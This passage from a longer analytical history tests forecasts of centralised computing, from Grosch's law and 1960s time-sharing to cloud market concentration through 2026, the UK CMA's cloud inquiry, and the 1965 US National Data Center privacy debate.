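where k depends on the technology of the time. A machine that costs twice as much does four times the work.

Suppose a $100,000 machine does one unit of work an hour. A buyer with $1 million can have ten of them, or one machine that costs ten times as much:

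| | Ten $100,000 machines | One $1 million machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grosch's law | 10 units | 100 units |
| Constant returns | 10 units | 10 units |

Under Grosch's law, a computer's work rises with the square of its cost, so one machine that costs ten times as much as a small one does ten times the work of ten small ones. A utility could therefore charge far less than a company would spend on its own small computer. If work rises only in proportion to cost, this advantage disappears. More generally, if work is proportional to cost raised to the power b, one machine that costs n times as much as a small one does n^(b−1) times the work of n small ones.

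If Grosch's law held without limit, computing would be a natural monopoly at any size, because splitting a given amount of work equally between two machines would always cost 41% more than doing it on one. But manufacturers only made machines up to a certain size. Once a utility had filled the largest model, it had to buy another, and a competitor with one full machine of that model would have the same hardware cost per unit. The law therefore supported forecasts of shared computing much better than forecasts of a national monopoly.

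### What the tests found

Kenneth Knight published the first large test of Grosch's law in two articles in the trade magazine *Datamation* in 1966 and 1968. They covered 225 computers from 1944 to 1963 and 63 from 1963 to 1967. He estimated each machine's speed from about 30 characteristics and compared it with the amount of machine time a dollar would rent. Grosch's law predicts that speed rises with the square of cost, an exponent of 2. Knight found exponents of 1.92 for scientific work and 2.18 for commercial work on machines of the 1950s and early 1960s. For the later group he found 2.5 and 3.1, which would give the $1 million machine an advantage of about 32 to 1 for scientific work and 126 to 1 for commercial work. The forecasters therefore had good evidence by the standards of the time.

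Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016) refitted Knight's data with modern software. The later exponents were about 2.9, roughly in line with his. But the exponent for early scientific work was 3.56, compared with Knight's 1.92, and the post could not explain the difference.

Knight's method was also open to criticism. Musgrave (1973) noted in *Economies of Scale in Computer Centers* that Knight had dropped machines that cost well above what his equation predicted, which left a tidier relationship than buyers had faced. Musgrave also described a 1966 study by Martin Solomon, who tested only five models, all from IBM's System/360 range. Solomon's results matched Grosch's law almost exactly for matrix multiplication, but the exponent was only about 1.5 for scanning fields of data. *Microeconomics and the Market for Computer Services* (1973) nevertheless reported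 that Knight and Solomon had both found the law generally valid.

These studies measured prices, which could differ from the cost of building the machines. IBM made 69% to 80% of American computer sales in every year from 1961 to 1967, so its pricing decisions could shape the results. Grosch conceded that manufacturers had used his law to set prices and that it had become partly self-fulfilling. If IBM was charging too much for small machines, a new company could make money by selling them for less.

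By the late 1970s, a single rule relating price to performance no longer fitted the computer market. Cale, Gremillion and McKenney (1979), in *Price/performance patterns of U. S. computer systems*, called measures such as Grosch's law "so oversimplified as to be meaningless". They modelled prices using several hardware characteristics and found two markets, one for large general-purpose systems, where prices were stable and predictable, and one for small business computers, where they were not.

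Ein-Dor (1985), in *Grosch's law re-revisited*, found that the law held within groups of computers of similar size and power but not between the groups. An invented example shows how that can happen:

| Machine | Price | Units of work | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small microcomputer | $5,000 | 1 | $5,000 |
| Large microcomputer | $10,000 | 4 | $2,500 |
| Small mainframe | $1 million | 100 | $10,000 |
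| Large mainframe | $2 million | 400 | $5,000 |

Among both microcomputers and mainframes, twice the money buys four times the work, as Grosch said. But the large microcomputer does each unit of work at half the cost of the large mainframe. A company therefore saves money by buying the larger model of whichever kind it chooses, but has no reason to replace its microcomputers with a mainframe. The computer-utility forecast depended on the comparison between the two kinds.

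A reply published in 1986, *Comments on "Grosch's law re-revisited"*, found that the relationship between price and power differed between classes of computer and depended on whether a machine was made by IBM or compatible with IBM's. The law no longer applied to minicomputers, the class between mainframes and microcomputers. Mendelson (1987), in *Economies of scale in computing*, went further, concluding that computing had constant returns to scale.

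Mendelson's result was disputed too. *Grosch's Law* (1988), a letter to the journal that had published his article, called the finding a tautology because he had started from a "true model" with constant returns. Random error in the speed measurements could bias results the other way, towards economies of scale. If cost were exactly proportional to speed, and errors added a third to the true variance of the logarithm of speed, a regression of cost on measured speed would give an exponent of 0.75 instead of 1. A $1 million machine would then appear to do about twice the work of ten $100,000 machines when it did the same amount.

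Shape of Code concludes that the public data on machines after Knight's are too sparse to show reliably whether mainframes and minicomputers had economies of scale. For business servers, *Enterprise computing* (Anderson, Grimaila and Richmond, 2005) found economies of scale in some product series and constant returns or diseconomies in others. Large machines in the 1960s were probably cheaper per unit of work, at least at the prices buyers paid, but the evidence that this still held across the whole market by the mid-1980s is weak.

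### The cost of sharing

Even when large machines were cheaper, most companies bought small ones. In his MIT thesis, *Economies of Scale in Computer Use*, Selwyn (1970) tried to explain why. He first checked whether the staff, supplies and buildings that a large computer needed cancelled out its advantage. In data on 1,039 federal government installations, doubling the rent of the hardware raised total operating expenses by only about 70%. He fitted this relationship to the averages of eight size groups, which hid much of the variation among installations. He then analysed nearly 10,000 computers at manufacturing firms and concluded that the most efficient size might be larger than any machine on sale.

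A firm that shared a computer had to pay for telephone lines and terminals, and the computer's owner needed extra hardware that could cost more than the basic processor. The software for a large time-sharing system might cost $6 million. Companies also wanted control of their own machines. Managers worried about the security of their data and about whether a computer would be available when they needed it, and some enjoyed the prestige of owning one. Moving to a shared machine usually meant rewriting programs, since those written for one computer seldom ran on another.

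Selwyn recommended that public policy encourage shared use of large systems. He thought regulating computing as a public utility would be justified only if sharing saved more than it cost, which would depend partly on future technology.

### Smaller machines

The technology developed in a direction that most of the forecasters had not considered. Gordon Bell, an engineer who had worked on early minicomputers, explains how in *Bell's Law for the birth and death of computer classes* (2007). He defines a computer class as a set of machines in one price range with similar programming environments, networks and user interfaces. His law is that a new, cheaper class appears about once a decade, each class creates its own industry, and cheaper classes eventually replace more expensive ones.

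The first mainframes of the early 1950s cost $1 million or more. In 1965, Digital Equipment Corporation introduced the PDP-8, which Bell calls the first minicomputer, for $18,000. By Grosch's law, a $1 million mainframe should have done about 3,000 times as much work as a PDP-8, but a laboratory that needed a computer to control one instrument had no use for the extra capacity.

About 90 companies entered the minicomputer market around 1970. Microprocessors, which put a whole processor on one chip, followed in 1971 and made the personal computer possible. Bell attributes the success of the cheaper classes partly to production volume, and estimates that costs fall by 10 to 15% each time total output doubles. At that rate, a model that sells a million units would cost 20 to 35% as much per unit as one that sells a thousand, because its output doubles ten more times. Computing still had economies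 of scale, but they came from making many identical machines, so a customer could benefit from them by buying a single small computer.

Grosch defended his law against the minicomputer. He argued that a cheap processor ran out of work in less than a second, and that adding the disks, printers and software it needed would make the system expensive. He was right that the processor was only part of the cost, but disks and printers also became much cheaper. In notes added to his conference paper in 2000, McCarthy admitted that he had not foreseen cheap printers or the personal computer, and wrote that nobody had imagined how far magnetic disks would improve.

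According to Bell, machines built from several microprocessors replaced traditional minicomputers around 1990 and traditional mainframes around 1995. Engineers then joined microprocessors into clusters that could be as large as a customer could afford. As a result, large central computers returned, built from the same kind of parts as small ones.

### What became of the time-sharing firms

The market at first seemed to follow the forecasts. In 1966 about 800 service bureaus, which sold computing to other firms, had revenues of $650 million, growing by 40% a year. Business Week forecast that sales of time-sharing would grow from $20 million in 1968 to $2.5 billion within five years. Shares in University Computing Company of Dallas rose from $1.50 to $155 in three years.

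The boom ended in 1969, when interest rates rose and investors stopped financing unprofitable technology companies. In May 1970 GE, which believed it had 40% of the time-sharing market, agreed to sell its computer business to Honeywell, except for time-sharing in the United States and Canada. It turned down as much as $200 million for that operation, which had never made a profit. Some firms survived by finding other customers. CompuServe, which started in 1969 by selling time on an insurance company's computer, opened an online service for owners of personal computers ten years later.

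According to History of Computer Communications, telephone charges made time-sharing unprofitable once terminals were more than a hundred miles from the computer. McCarthy had expected shared lines to solve this problem. The charges reflected AT&T's protected monopoly as well as technical costs. Cheaper lines would have helped the time-sharing firms, but the price of small computers would still have fallen.

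The law also limited two obvious candidates to run a computer utility. Under antitrust settlements in 1956, AT&T had to stay out of unregulated businesses and IBM had to manage its service bureau as an independent company. IBM still had a nationwide system of time-sharing centres by 1966, and GE, which faced no such restriction, failed to make money. The FCC opened an inquiry into computing in 1966 and decided in 1971 not to regulate data-processing services. The market remained open to new companies, so the forecast was tested more fairly than Vail's forecast about telephones.

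### Wrong, or forty years early?

Public cloud computing, in which companies rent computing over the Internet from large data centres, took off after Amazon began selling it in 2006. It looks much like what Parkhill and Drucker described. Whether it is fair to call them right but about forty years early depends on what each said about timing.

The scores below use the 30% margin from Mullins's study.

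| Forecast | Deadline | What had happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irwin: data centres sell computing to the public | 1976 | Businesses bought it, but very few households did | Held in part |
| Drucker: a typical large company owns no computer | 1987 | Large companies owned many | Failed |
| GE: in-house computers are rare | About 1989 | They were common | Failed |
| Greenberger: online service is as common as the telephone in 1964 | 2000 | About half of American adults were online in 2000, and nearly 80% by 2011 | Held |
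| Greenberger: one or two firms dominate | None; scored for 2000 | Many firms competed | Failed |

Drucker's margin ran from 1981 to 1993, so even the start of the public cloud came 13 years too late. Greenberger's margin was almost 11 years because he was looking 36 years ahead, and Internet use reached the 1964 level of telephone ownership just as that margin ended. He said little in his forecast about who would own the machines, and most people went online with their own computers.

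Neither McCarthy's 1961 forecast nor Parkhill's had a deadline. Both would have looked wrong in 1995, when companies and households were buying their own computers in enormous numbers, but they looked prescient by 2015. No date could have proved McCarthy's "someday" wrong, which is a good reason to give him less credit than someone who had named 2006.

The prediction that companies would rent computing, though it set no deadline, was closer to the truth than the usual explanation of why they would. According to Shape of Code, today's large systems save money through bulk discounts and by spreading fixed costs over many machines. Neither saving depends on Grosch's claim that a large processor is cheaper per calculation than a small one.

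The date also mattered to anyone acting on the forecast. A company that took Drucker's advice literally in 1967 would have planned to give up its computers just before they became cheap. Similarly, if the FCC had licensed a monopoly utility to exploit the economies of large machines, that utility would have had a strong reason to oppose small ones, as Bell had opposed the Carterfone.

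## Public cloud computing, 2006 to 2026

Amazon opened its cloud business in 2006, and Microsoft, Google and many smaller firms followed. By the third quarter of 2026 businesses were spending $168 billion a quarter on cloud services, and a company could run all its software without owning a server.

The growth of the cloud revived two forecasts that people often treat as one. The first, that a few firms would dominate the cloud, is a centralisation claim. The second, that nearly all computing would move to the cloud, is not, because companies could close their data centres and spread the work among hundreds of providers. The first could also come true without the second, if three firms shared a cloud market that handled only a modest part of the world's computing.

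### Five computers

Greg Papadopoulos, the chief technology officer of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, predicted in a 2006 blog post that "more or less, five hyperscale, pan-global broadband computing services giants" would dominate. He was playing on a remark often attributed to Thomas J. Watson of IBM, that the world needed only five computers.

He expected computing to resemble the energy industry, with about half a dozen global companies, a few dozen national or regional ones, and some specialists. The largest firms would buy most of the others, as Google had just bought YouTube. He listed Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Amazon, eBay and Salesforce as the obvious candidates, but would not bet on any of them. He thought the largest of the five might be Chinese. Sun hoped to sell equipment to the giants, as General Electric and Siemens sell it to power companies, and unlike Vail, he did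 not expect his own company to run the system.

Nicholas Carr's *The Big Switch* (2008) was mainly about companies moving their computing out of their own buildings. Like Drucker in 1967, Carr compared computers with private power plants, which American factories gave up in the early twentieth century. He doubted that the corporate IT department would survive in its familiar form. Neither he nor Papadopoulos named a year.

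The comparison with electricity leaves out the difficulty of changing suppliers, which matters for concentration. A factory can change its power supplier without changing its machines, because a kilowatt-hour is the same from any supplier. A cloud provider has its own programming interfaces and holds the customer's data, so a customer who leaves may have to rewrite software and move files.

### Market shares

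Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimates what businesses spend on cloud infrastructure each quarter. Its total covers rented processing, storage and networking (infrastructure as a service), tools for building and running applications (platform as a service), and private clouds that a provider hosts for a single customer. Its *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 61%, 62% and 63% in the third quarters of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Quarterly spending grew from $68 billion to $107 billion over the same two years.

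The three firms' market share in 2026 depends on whether the market includes hosted private clouds. With those included, their share was 63%, the same as in late 2025. Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026) puts their share of the public cloud alone at 67%, down slightly from 68% a year earlier in the group's *Q2 Cloud Market Nears $100 Billion Milestone*.

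The newest market shares are lower. Synergy's estimates, reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), are 26% for Amazon, 19% for Microsoft and 16% for Google, a total of 61%.

| Quarter | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | All three | Whole market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 29% | 20% | 13% | 63% | $107 billion |
| Q2 2026 | 28% | 20% | 15% | 63% | $143 billion |
| Q3 2026 | 26% | 19% | 16% | 61% | $168 billion |

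(The first row adds up to 62% because of rounding.)

The three firms' combined share has therefore returned to its level of three years earlier, in a market about two and a half times the size. Spending with them rose by roughly half in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while spending with all other providers rose by about 65%. Amazon, which had a little over 32% of the market in 2021, lost the most market share, although its cloud revenue still grew by 39% over the same 12 months.

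Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of firms' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The published shares for the third quarter of 2026 give about 1,360, nearly all of it from the three leaders (26² + 19² + 16² = 1,293). American merger guidelines classify markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The same three firms contributed 1,410 a year earlier, so by this measure the worldwide market has become slightly less concentrated.

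Papadopoulos was right about the general shape of the market, which has a few global giants, some mid-sized firms and many small ones. The three leaders were all among the six companies he named. He predicted too many giants, however. Oracle and Alibaba come next with only 4% of the market each. Alibaba is the largest Chinese provider but is far from the largest in the world.

### The new entrants

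Most of the recent challengers are neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out the chips used for AI. The largest, CoreWeave, went from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in quarterly cloud revenue in two years and had joined the ten largest providers by the end of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. By mid-2026 nine neoclouds were among the top 40.

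Haranas lists CoreWeave with 2% of the market in the third quarter of 2026, along with two newcomers to the top ten, SpaceX (3%) and the AI developer Anthropic (2%). Newcomers can reach the top ten within two or three years, so the market is open to entry, at least for firms with access to chips and a great deal of capital.

The new firms may not last. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many would struggle to become profitable and that "there will be consolidation". Much of their business depends on a few very large customers. *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in 2026. Microsoft supplied 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, so part of CoreWeave's growth came from Microsoft renting capacity it lacked. The Information's *Neocloud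 Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* reports that investors have begun to worry about the neoclouds' debts.

ServerNews' *Gartner* (2026) reports that the research firm Gartner expects neoclouds to have 20% of a $267 billion AI cloud market by 2030. If that is right, the newcomers will keep a sizeable share of the market without displacing the older firms.

### How much computing moved

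The forecasts that nearly all computing would move to the cloud were more specific than Papadopoulos's, and most had deadlines. Cappuccio (2018), in *Gartner opinion*, gave a planning assumption that 80% of enterprises would have shut down their traditional data centre by 2025, compared with 10% at the time. He reasoned that managers would place each piece of software wherever it suited the business, based on distance to customers, laws on where data could be kept, and cost. The company's own data centre would become a "legacy holding area" for whatever could not go elsewhere.

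Cappuccio didn't expect everything to go to a few cloud firms. His article gives colocation a large role, in which a company puts its own servers in a building that someone else runs. A company could therefore fulfil his forecast and still own every machine it used.

Oracle, which sells both cloud services and the database software that many companies run themselves, made a similar-sounding forecast. Communications of the ACM's *The Shuttering of Corporate Datacenters* reports its prediction that 80% of enterprise workloads would move to the cloud by 2025, with no definition of "enterprise workloads" or "the cloud". A workload is a program or group of programs that a company runs, so a payroll system and a page on an internal website could each count as one. "The cloud" is just as vague, because Oracle also sells a version of its cloud that it installs in the customer's building.

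In early 2018 the network equipment company Cisco forecast in its Global Cloud Index that cloud data centres would handle 94% of all workloads by 2021. Its definition of cloud included private clouds, which a company can run for itself on its own premises. Cisco expected about 73% of cloud workloads, or 69% of all workloads, to be in public clouds, which would leave nearly a third outside them.

The size of companies' data centres is also a poor guide to how much work they have moved to the cloud. Richard Villars of the research firm IDC told Communications of the ACM that virtualisation, which lets one physical server do the work of several, allowed companies to do the same work in 40 or 50% of the space. He expected companies to need about half as much data-centre space in 2023 as in 2014. Part of that reduction would have happened even if no company had rented cloud computing.

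### What the surveys found

Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, asked companies where they run their workloads. The companies estimated that 46% ran in third-party facilities and 44% in their own data centres. Uptime, which certifies data centres and advises their operators, has asked this question for several years, and 2026 was the first time that third parties were ahead.

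The remaining 10% ran in server closets and IT rooms, which are too basic for Uptime to count as data centres. These are usually on the company's own premises, so companies still ran about 54% of their workloads in-house. The other 46% covers much more than the public cloud, including colocation, hosting and subscription software. Colocation and the public cloud together accounted for 31%, up from 24% in 2020.

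The share of workloads in the companies' own large data centres fell from 58% to 38%. Colocation and the public cloud gained only 7 of those 20 points. The rest went to hosting, subscription software, small edge sites near users, and server closets.

Several features of the survey limit what it can show:

- Only 295 people answered this question in 2026. If companies' answers typically differ from the average by 30 percentage points, the margin of error on each figure is about 3.4 points, which is larger than the gap between 46% and 44%.
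- The answers are rough estimates, and Uptime did not weight them by capacity. A bank with enormous data centres counts the same as a company with one small room.
- The question leaves out much of the software and many of the consumer services that run in the largest cloud data centres.
- Uptime surveys people who own or run data centres. A company that closed its last one in 2022 is unlikely to be in the sample, so the survey probably understates the number of closures.

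The last problem matters most for Cappuccio's forecast, which was about the share of companies that would close their data centres, not about workloads. As a rough check, if 80% of the companies in the sample had no data centre, the average share of workloads in companies' own data centres could be at most 20%, even if the other companies ran everything themselves. The average was 44%, so the sample would have to be very unrepresentative for the forecast to be right about companies in general.

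A separate estimate also suggests that computing is much less concentrated than the cloud market. TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3* quotes Roy Illsley, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, who estimated that the cloud ran 36% of all workloads in 2025, the same share as companies' own premises. If the three leaders' share of cloud workloads matched their 61% share of cloud spending, they would run roughly 22% of all workloads (0.61 × 0.36). This calculation is crude because a dollar of spending doesn't buy the same amount of work everywhere.

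Donnellan and colleagues note that operators have often overestimated how much they would move to third parties. Uptime's respondents predicted that third parties would have 48% of workloads by 2028, only two points more than in 2026. The share who named data security as an obstacle to using the cloud rose from 60% in 2024 to 68% in 2026, and the share who named regulation rose from 44% to 55%. Some customers outside the United States are also wary of keeping their data with American companies. AI could push companies towards the cloud, because few can house or cool the newest chips themselves.

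### The forecast that the cloud would end

While Gartner and Oracle were predicting the end of the company data centre, the investor Peter Levine was predicting the end of the cloud. He expected computing to move to the edge, meaning devices such as cars, drones and robots that process data where they collect it. *The End of Cloud Computing* (Levine, 2019) is the published version of a talk he gave at a 2017 conference held by his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz.

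His main argument was that devices would produce too much data, and need answers too quickly, to rely on distant data centres. By his figures, a self-driving car produces about 10 gigabytes of data a mile, and it can't wait for a data centre to decide whether it has seen a stop sign. He thought the "sensor data explosion will kill the cloud". He also thought computing moved in cycles. It had been centralised on mainframes, dispersed to personal computers and centralised again in the cloud, so he expected it to disperse again.

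Levine qualified his prediction considerably. He expected machine-learning systems to keep learning in the cloud from the data that devices sent back, and subscription software to stay there. He said investors should look five or ten years ahead, which implies a deadline of about 2027.

Levine was right about cars, which process their sensor data on board. He also expected trained machine-learning systems to run mainly on devices, but the most widely used ones, chatbots and coding assistants, run mostly in data centres. Synergy found that spending on cloud services specific to generative AI grew by 165% in the year to mid-2026. The edge sites in Uptime's survey, which don't include cars or phones, accounted for about 6% of workloads. Cheap processors spread to billions of devices, as Levine expected, but the cloud market grew faster than before.

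The same 30% margin as before extends Gartner's deadline to about 2027. Uptime's respondents expect so little change by 2028 that waiting for the extended deadline to pass is unlikely to alter the verdict.

| Forecast | Deadline | What had happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papadopoulos: about five global giants | None; scored for 2026 | Three firms had 61% of cloud spending, but companies still ran much of their own computing | Held in part |
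| Carr: companies give up their own computers | None; scored for 2026 | Third parties had 46% of workloads in Uptime's survey | Held in part |
| Gartner: 80% of enterprises close their data centres | 2025 | Companies ran 44% of workloads in their own data centres | Failed |
| Oracle: 80% of enterprise workloads in the cloud | 2025 | About 36% of all workloads, by Omdia's estimate | Failed |
| Cisco: 94% of workloads in cloud data centres | 2021 | No later count uses the same definition | Not scored |
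| Levine: the edge replaces the cloud | About 2027 | Cloud spending grew by 55% in a year | Failing so far |

Papadopoulos's title was about the world's computers, and on that reading his forecast came true for only one layer. If he is read as talking only about firms that sell computing, the forecast would score "held".

### Scale or lock-in

No government gave Amazon, Microsoft or Google an exclusive licence, so their position did not come from legal protection like the Bell System's. The two main remaining explanations are economies of scale and lock-in. The difference matters because a regulator can act on exit fees to reduce lock-in, but breaking up a firm whose size lowers its costs might raise prices.

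The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British competition regulator, investigated cloud services for nearly two years and concluded in *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) that competition was not working well. In infrastructure services, Microsoft and Amazon each had between 30 and 40% of the market, which the CMA defined as the UK and the European Economic Area, and Google had between 5 and 10%. Microsoft's and Amazon's shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 1,800, so this market was considerably more concentrated than the worldwide one.

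The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found economies of scale in cloud computing. A new provider must also spend heavily on data centres, networks and servers before it can sell anything, and it can't recover most of that money if it leaves the market. The leaders also offer a broad range of services, which customers value and small firms can't easily match.

Scale explains why the market has few large firms, but not why these particular firms should stay ahead. The leaders' costs may be lower than a small rival's, but the market has grown so much that a third or fourth firm can also become very large. Google's 16% of the market in the third quarter of 2026 was worth about $27 billion, while Amazon, the leader, took at most about $22 billion in the same quarter of 2023. Google should therefore now be able to match any savings Amazon had from its size then. Joskow's point that a growing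 market can end a natural monopoly applies here, though nobody has published a cost study showing the size at which a cloud firm stops gaining savings.

The evidence for lock-in is more direct. The CMA found that fewer than 1% of customers switch provider in a year. More customers use several providers, but these are mainly large customers, and even they usually spend most with one. Microsoft and Amazon had also earned returns well above their cost of capital for several years. If economies of scale were the only factor, competition should have made a few equally large firms pass more of the savings on to customers.

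A low switching rate hurts rivals less while the market is growing. Suppose customers spend £100 million a year, £10 million of it with smaller providers. If spending stays flat and 1% of the leaders' customers move to the smaller providers, those providers end up with £10.9 million, or just under 11%. If spending instead grows by 30%, roughly the British rate since 2020, and the smaller providers also win 30% of the new spending, they reach £19.9 million, or about 15%. In practice they may do worse, because much of the new spending comes from existing customers, who tend to add to the accounts they already have. Once growth slows, rivals will have to win customers from the leaders, and lock-in will matter more.

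#### Exit fees and technical barriers

Cloud providers charge customers "egress fees" for moving data out. Suppose a provider charges 2p a month to store a gigabyte and 6p to move it out. A company with a million gigabytes pays £20,000 a month for storage and would pay £60,000 to leave, the equivalent of three months' storage. That is a nuisance, but it wouldn't trap the company. If the company instead keeps its data there and uses a rival's software to analyse all of it every month, it pays the £60,000 every month, and its monthly bill from the first provider rises to £80,000. Egress fees can therefore discourage customers from combining providers even more than from leaving. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that the fees weigh most heavily on smaller customers and on those that store a lot of data relative to their spending.

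The technical barriers are probably harder to remove. Providers' services differ in their features and interfaces, staff trained on one system may not know another, and delays in sending data between clouds can slow an application. Some of the differences come from innovation, which customers told the CMA they valued.

The CMA rejected some complaints about the large providers. It found that rivals could compete profitably against the discounts many customers receive for promising to spend a certain amount. It also decided that the free credits large providers give new customers were not harming competition, though they might if they became more generous.

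#### Microsoft's licences

The investigation's third main finding was about Microsoft's software licensing. Many companies depend on Microsoft products such as Windows Server and the SQL Server database, and can run them on any of the large clouds. Microsoft sometimes charges Amazon and Google more for these products than it charges some of its own cloud customers, and it doesn't let customers transfer certain existing licences to Amazon's or Google's cloud. Companies use some of the products far more on Microsoft's cloud than on the others, and the CMA thought Microsoft's licensing practices were at least part of the reason.

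Microsoft's licensing advantage has little to do with the cost of running data centres, and a change in its terms could end it. But the CMA's evidence is about harm to Amazon and Google, two of the three leaders. The licences help explain why Microsoft gained on Amazon, but they are much weaker evidence about why three firms, rather than ten, have most of the market.

#### AI and the ordinary cloud

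The CMA's findings suggest that the rise of the neoclouds doesn't show that lock-in is weak. In 2025 it concluded that renting AI chips was not a substitute for ordinary cloud services and that a small number of customers, mostly AI developers, accounted for most of the renting. A retailer whose website and customer records are on Amazon's cloud can't move them to a firm that only rents out AI chips, so CoreWeave's growth does little to limit what Amazon charges the retailer. The three leaders' worldwide share could fall for years without their older customers having any more choice. The CMA did expect AI to affect customers' choice of provider more over time.

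### Britain's voluntary commitments

The inquiry recommended that the CMA consider giving Microsoft and Amazon "strategic market status" in cloud services, a legal designation that would let it impose binding rules on them. The CMA's board instead accepted voluntary steps from both companies, set out in *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), published on 31 March. The companies agreed to drop exit fees for British customers who switch provider, lower the fees for customers who use several clouds at once, and connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. The board said it would review progress after six months and could still use its formal powers.

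The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found no material progress on Microsoft's licences, so its board decided to open a strategic market status investigation in May into Microsoft's business software, including Windows and its office programs. The investigation could take up to nine months, and a designation would give the CMA a way to change the licensing terms.

Kirkwood (2026), in *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*, notes that the CMA's board departed from its own inquiry's recommendation, three years after the regulators first looked seriously at the market. The campaign group Balanced Economy argued that voluntary commitments tend to be too general and hard to enforce. Critics also questioned the regulator's independence because its chair, Doug Gurr, used to work for Amazon, although he took no part in the decision. The CMA defended the voluntary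 approach on the grounds that customers would get lower fees at once, whereas a designation followed by legally binding requirements would take much longer.

The companies' voluntary commitments in Britain were a smaller concession than they appear, because the European Union's Data Act was already going to ban switching fees from 2027. Kirkwood notes that several of the commitments matched obligations in the Act, which also forbids providers to put technical or contractual obstacles in the way of customers who want to leave.

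These changes will give a rough test of the two explanations. If exit fees were a major cause of concentration, the switching rate should rise well above 1% a year once the fees end, and smaller providers should gain customers outside AI. If the rate hardly moves, the technical barriers or the leaders' lower costs are the more likely cause. The technical barriers may shrink anyway, since the CMA expects AI coding tools to reduce the work of moving software between clouds.

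## The proposed US National Data Center and its successors

In 1965 American economists proposed that the federal government gather its statistical records into one national data centre. Many supporters and opponents thought computers would lead to such pooling anyway. The government dropped the plan within five years, and agencies kept their files separate for decades, though they learned to compare them. Since 2025 a president who wants to remove the barriers between the files has reopened the question of pooling them.

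### The proposal

A committee of the Social Science Research Council, led by the Yale economist Richard Ruggles, spent three years finding out what data federal agencies held. Kraus (2013) reports in *Statistical Déjà Vu*, a history of the proposal, that 20 agencies had more than 600 major data sets on about 100 million punched cards and 30,000 computer tapes. Researchers often didn't know which data existed, although the public had paid for them. The committee recommended a centre that would preserve the data and open them to scholars inside and outside the government.

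Two more reports followed. Edgar Dunn, a consultant to the Bureau of the Budget, argued that researchers needed linked records more than a warehouse. A study of whether job training raises earnings, for example, has to connect each person's training record with a later record of their pay. In October 1966 a committee under the economist Carl Kaysen recommended a National Data Center that would collect the records, make them compatible and set common rules on disclosure. The plan would have centralised control as well as the technical work, because the centre and the Census Bureau would both report to a new director in the Executive Office of the President.

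Kaysen's committee expected the center to let the government process and store data more cheaply, and people and businesses fill in fewer forms. Dunn thought the government could assemble a first collection of 9,000 tapes for about $260,000, or roughly $29 a tape, according to *The Federal Data Center*, a Library of Congress report (Chartrand, 1968).

That price covered only records already on tape. The Senate's *Interim Report of the Select Committee on Small Business* noted that agencies had automated only a quarter of federal reports and records, and warned of "enormous initial costs" for the rest. A former government statistician, A.C. Rosander, complained that Kaysen's committee had not substantiated the savings it claimed. The Census Bureau thought that most of the government's statistical records could not yet be matched, and that matching the others would be very costly.

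### Gallagher's hearings

Cornelius Gallagher, a Democrat from New Jersey, chaired a House subcommittee on the invasion of privacy, which held hearings on the plan in July 1966. He said he wanted guidelines that would protect privacy while letting the government work more efficiently and scholars do their research. But the plan's supporters could not explain how their centre would differ from a system for compiling dossiers on individuals. Time wrote that Gallagher and others saw the centre as a "computerized fact vampire".

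The supporters reasonably answered that they wanted statistics about groups and had no interest in any one person. However, linking two files person by person requires a name or number that identifies each person in both. A centre that did what Dunn wanted would therefore hold the raw material for dossiers, whatever its staff intended. Chartrand lists the sources of about 8,400 of the first tapes, 7,200 of which came from the tax and social security agencies. Gallagher accepted that the planners meant no harm, but he worried about what "an innocent statistical center could turn into" as officials pressed to add more information.

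Ruggles replied that a single centre could protect people better than agencies that had abused their own files. Kaysen thought Congress could write a law separating statistical records from personnel or police files, and that better economic policy would outweigh a small risk. Dunn later called his report's neglect of privacy "a gigantic oversight".

In 1967 the Bureau of the Budget scaled back its plan, promising that the centre would hold only summaries and samples, so most people would not appear in it. Its staff drafted a bill, but nobody introduced it. In August 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing the centre until engineers had fully explored how to protect privacy. By 1970 the budget office had stopped working on the centre, and Congress had stopped the plan without ever voting on it.

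### Westin and Baker's test

Many people doubted that stopping one centre would make much difference. In 1968 an article in *Look* magazine argued that agencies could already match each other's data, so the country had a data centre in practice. Some agencies and companies had announced plans for "total" consolidation of their files. Alan Westin, a professor of law and government at Columbia University, summarised the common belief that computers "inevitably lead organizations" to collect more intrusive information, merge separate files and share them more widely.

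Westin and the sociologist Michael Baker tested that belief in a three-year project for the National Academy of Sciences, published as *Databanks in a Free Society* (1972). According to Westin's summary of the book in *Computers and Automation* (1973), their team visited 55 organisations with some of the most advanced computer systems, including the Social Security Administration, the FBI's crime information centre and Bank of America. They described 14 of these in detail, including how each had kept records before and after it bought computers. They also received more than 1,500 replies to a postal survey. Gallagher, Dunn and Ruggles all sat on the project's advisory group.

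Westin and Baker's team found that computers were not yet having the predicted effects in the overwhelming majority of the organisations it visited, and that none of the announced plans for total consolidation had succeeded. Organisations had mostly kept their old rules about what to collect and whom to share it with, and computerisation had not changed whether people could inspect their files. Even the most computerised organisations kept their most sensitive information on paper. Westin and Baker partly blamed the public's mistaken beliefs on managers who had exaggerated what their systems could do.

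Computers had given organisations more complete records and faster answers, and had greatly expanded the exchange of data between bodies that already shared it, such as police forces. They had also made possible some large databases that nobody could have kept on paper.

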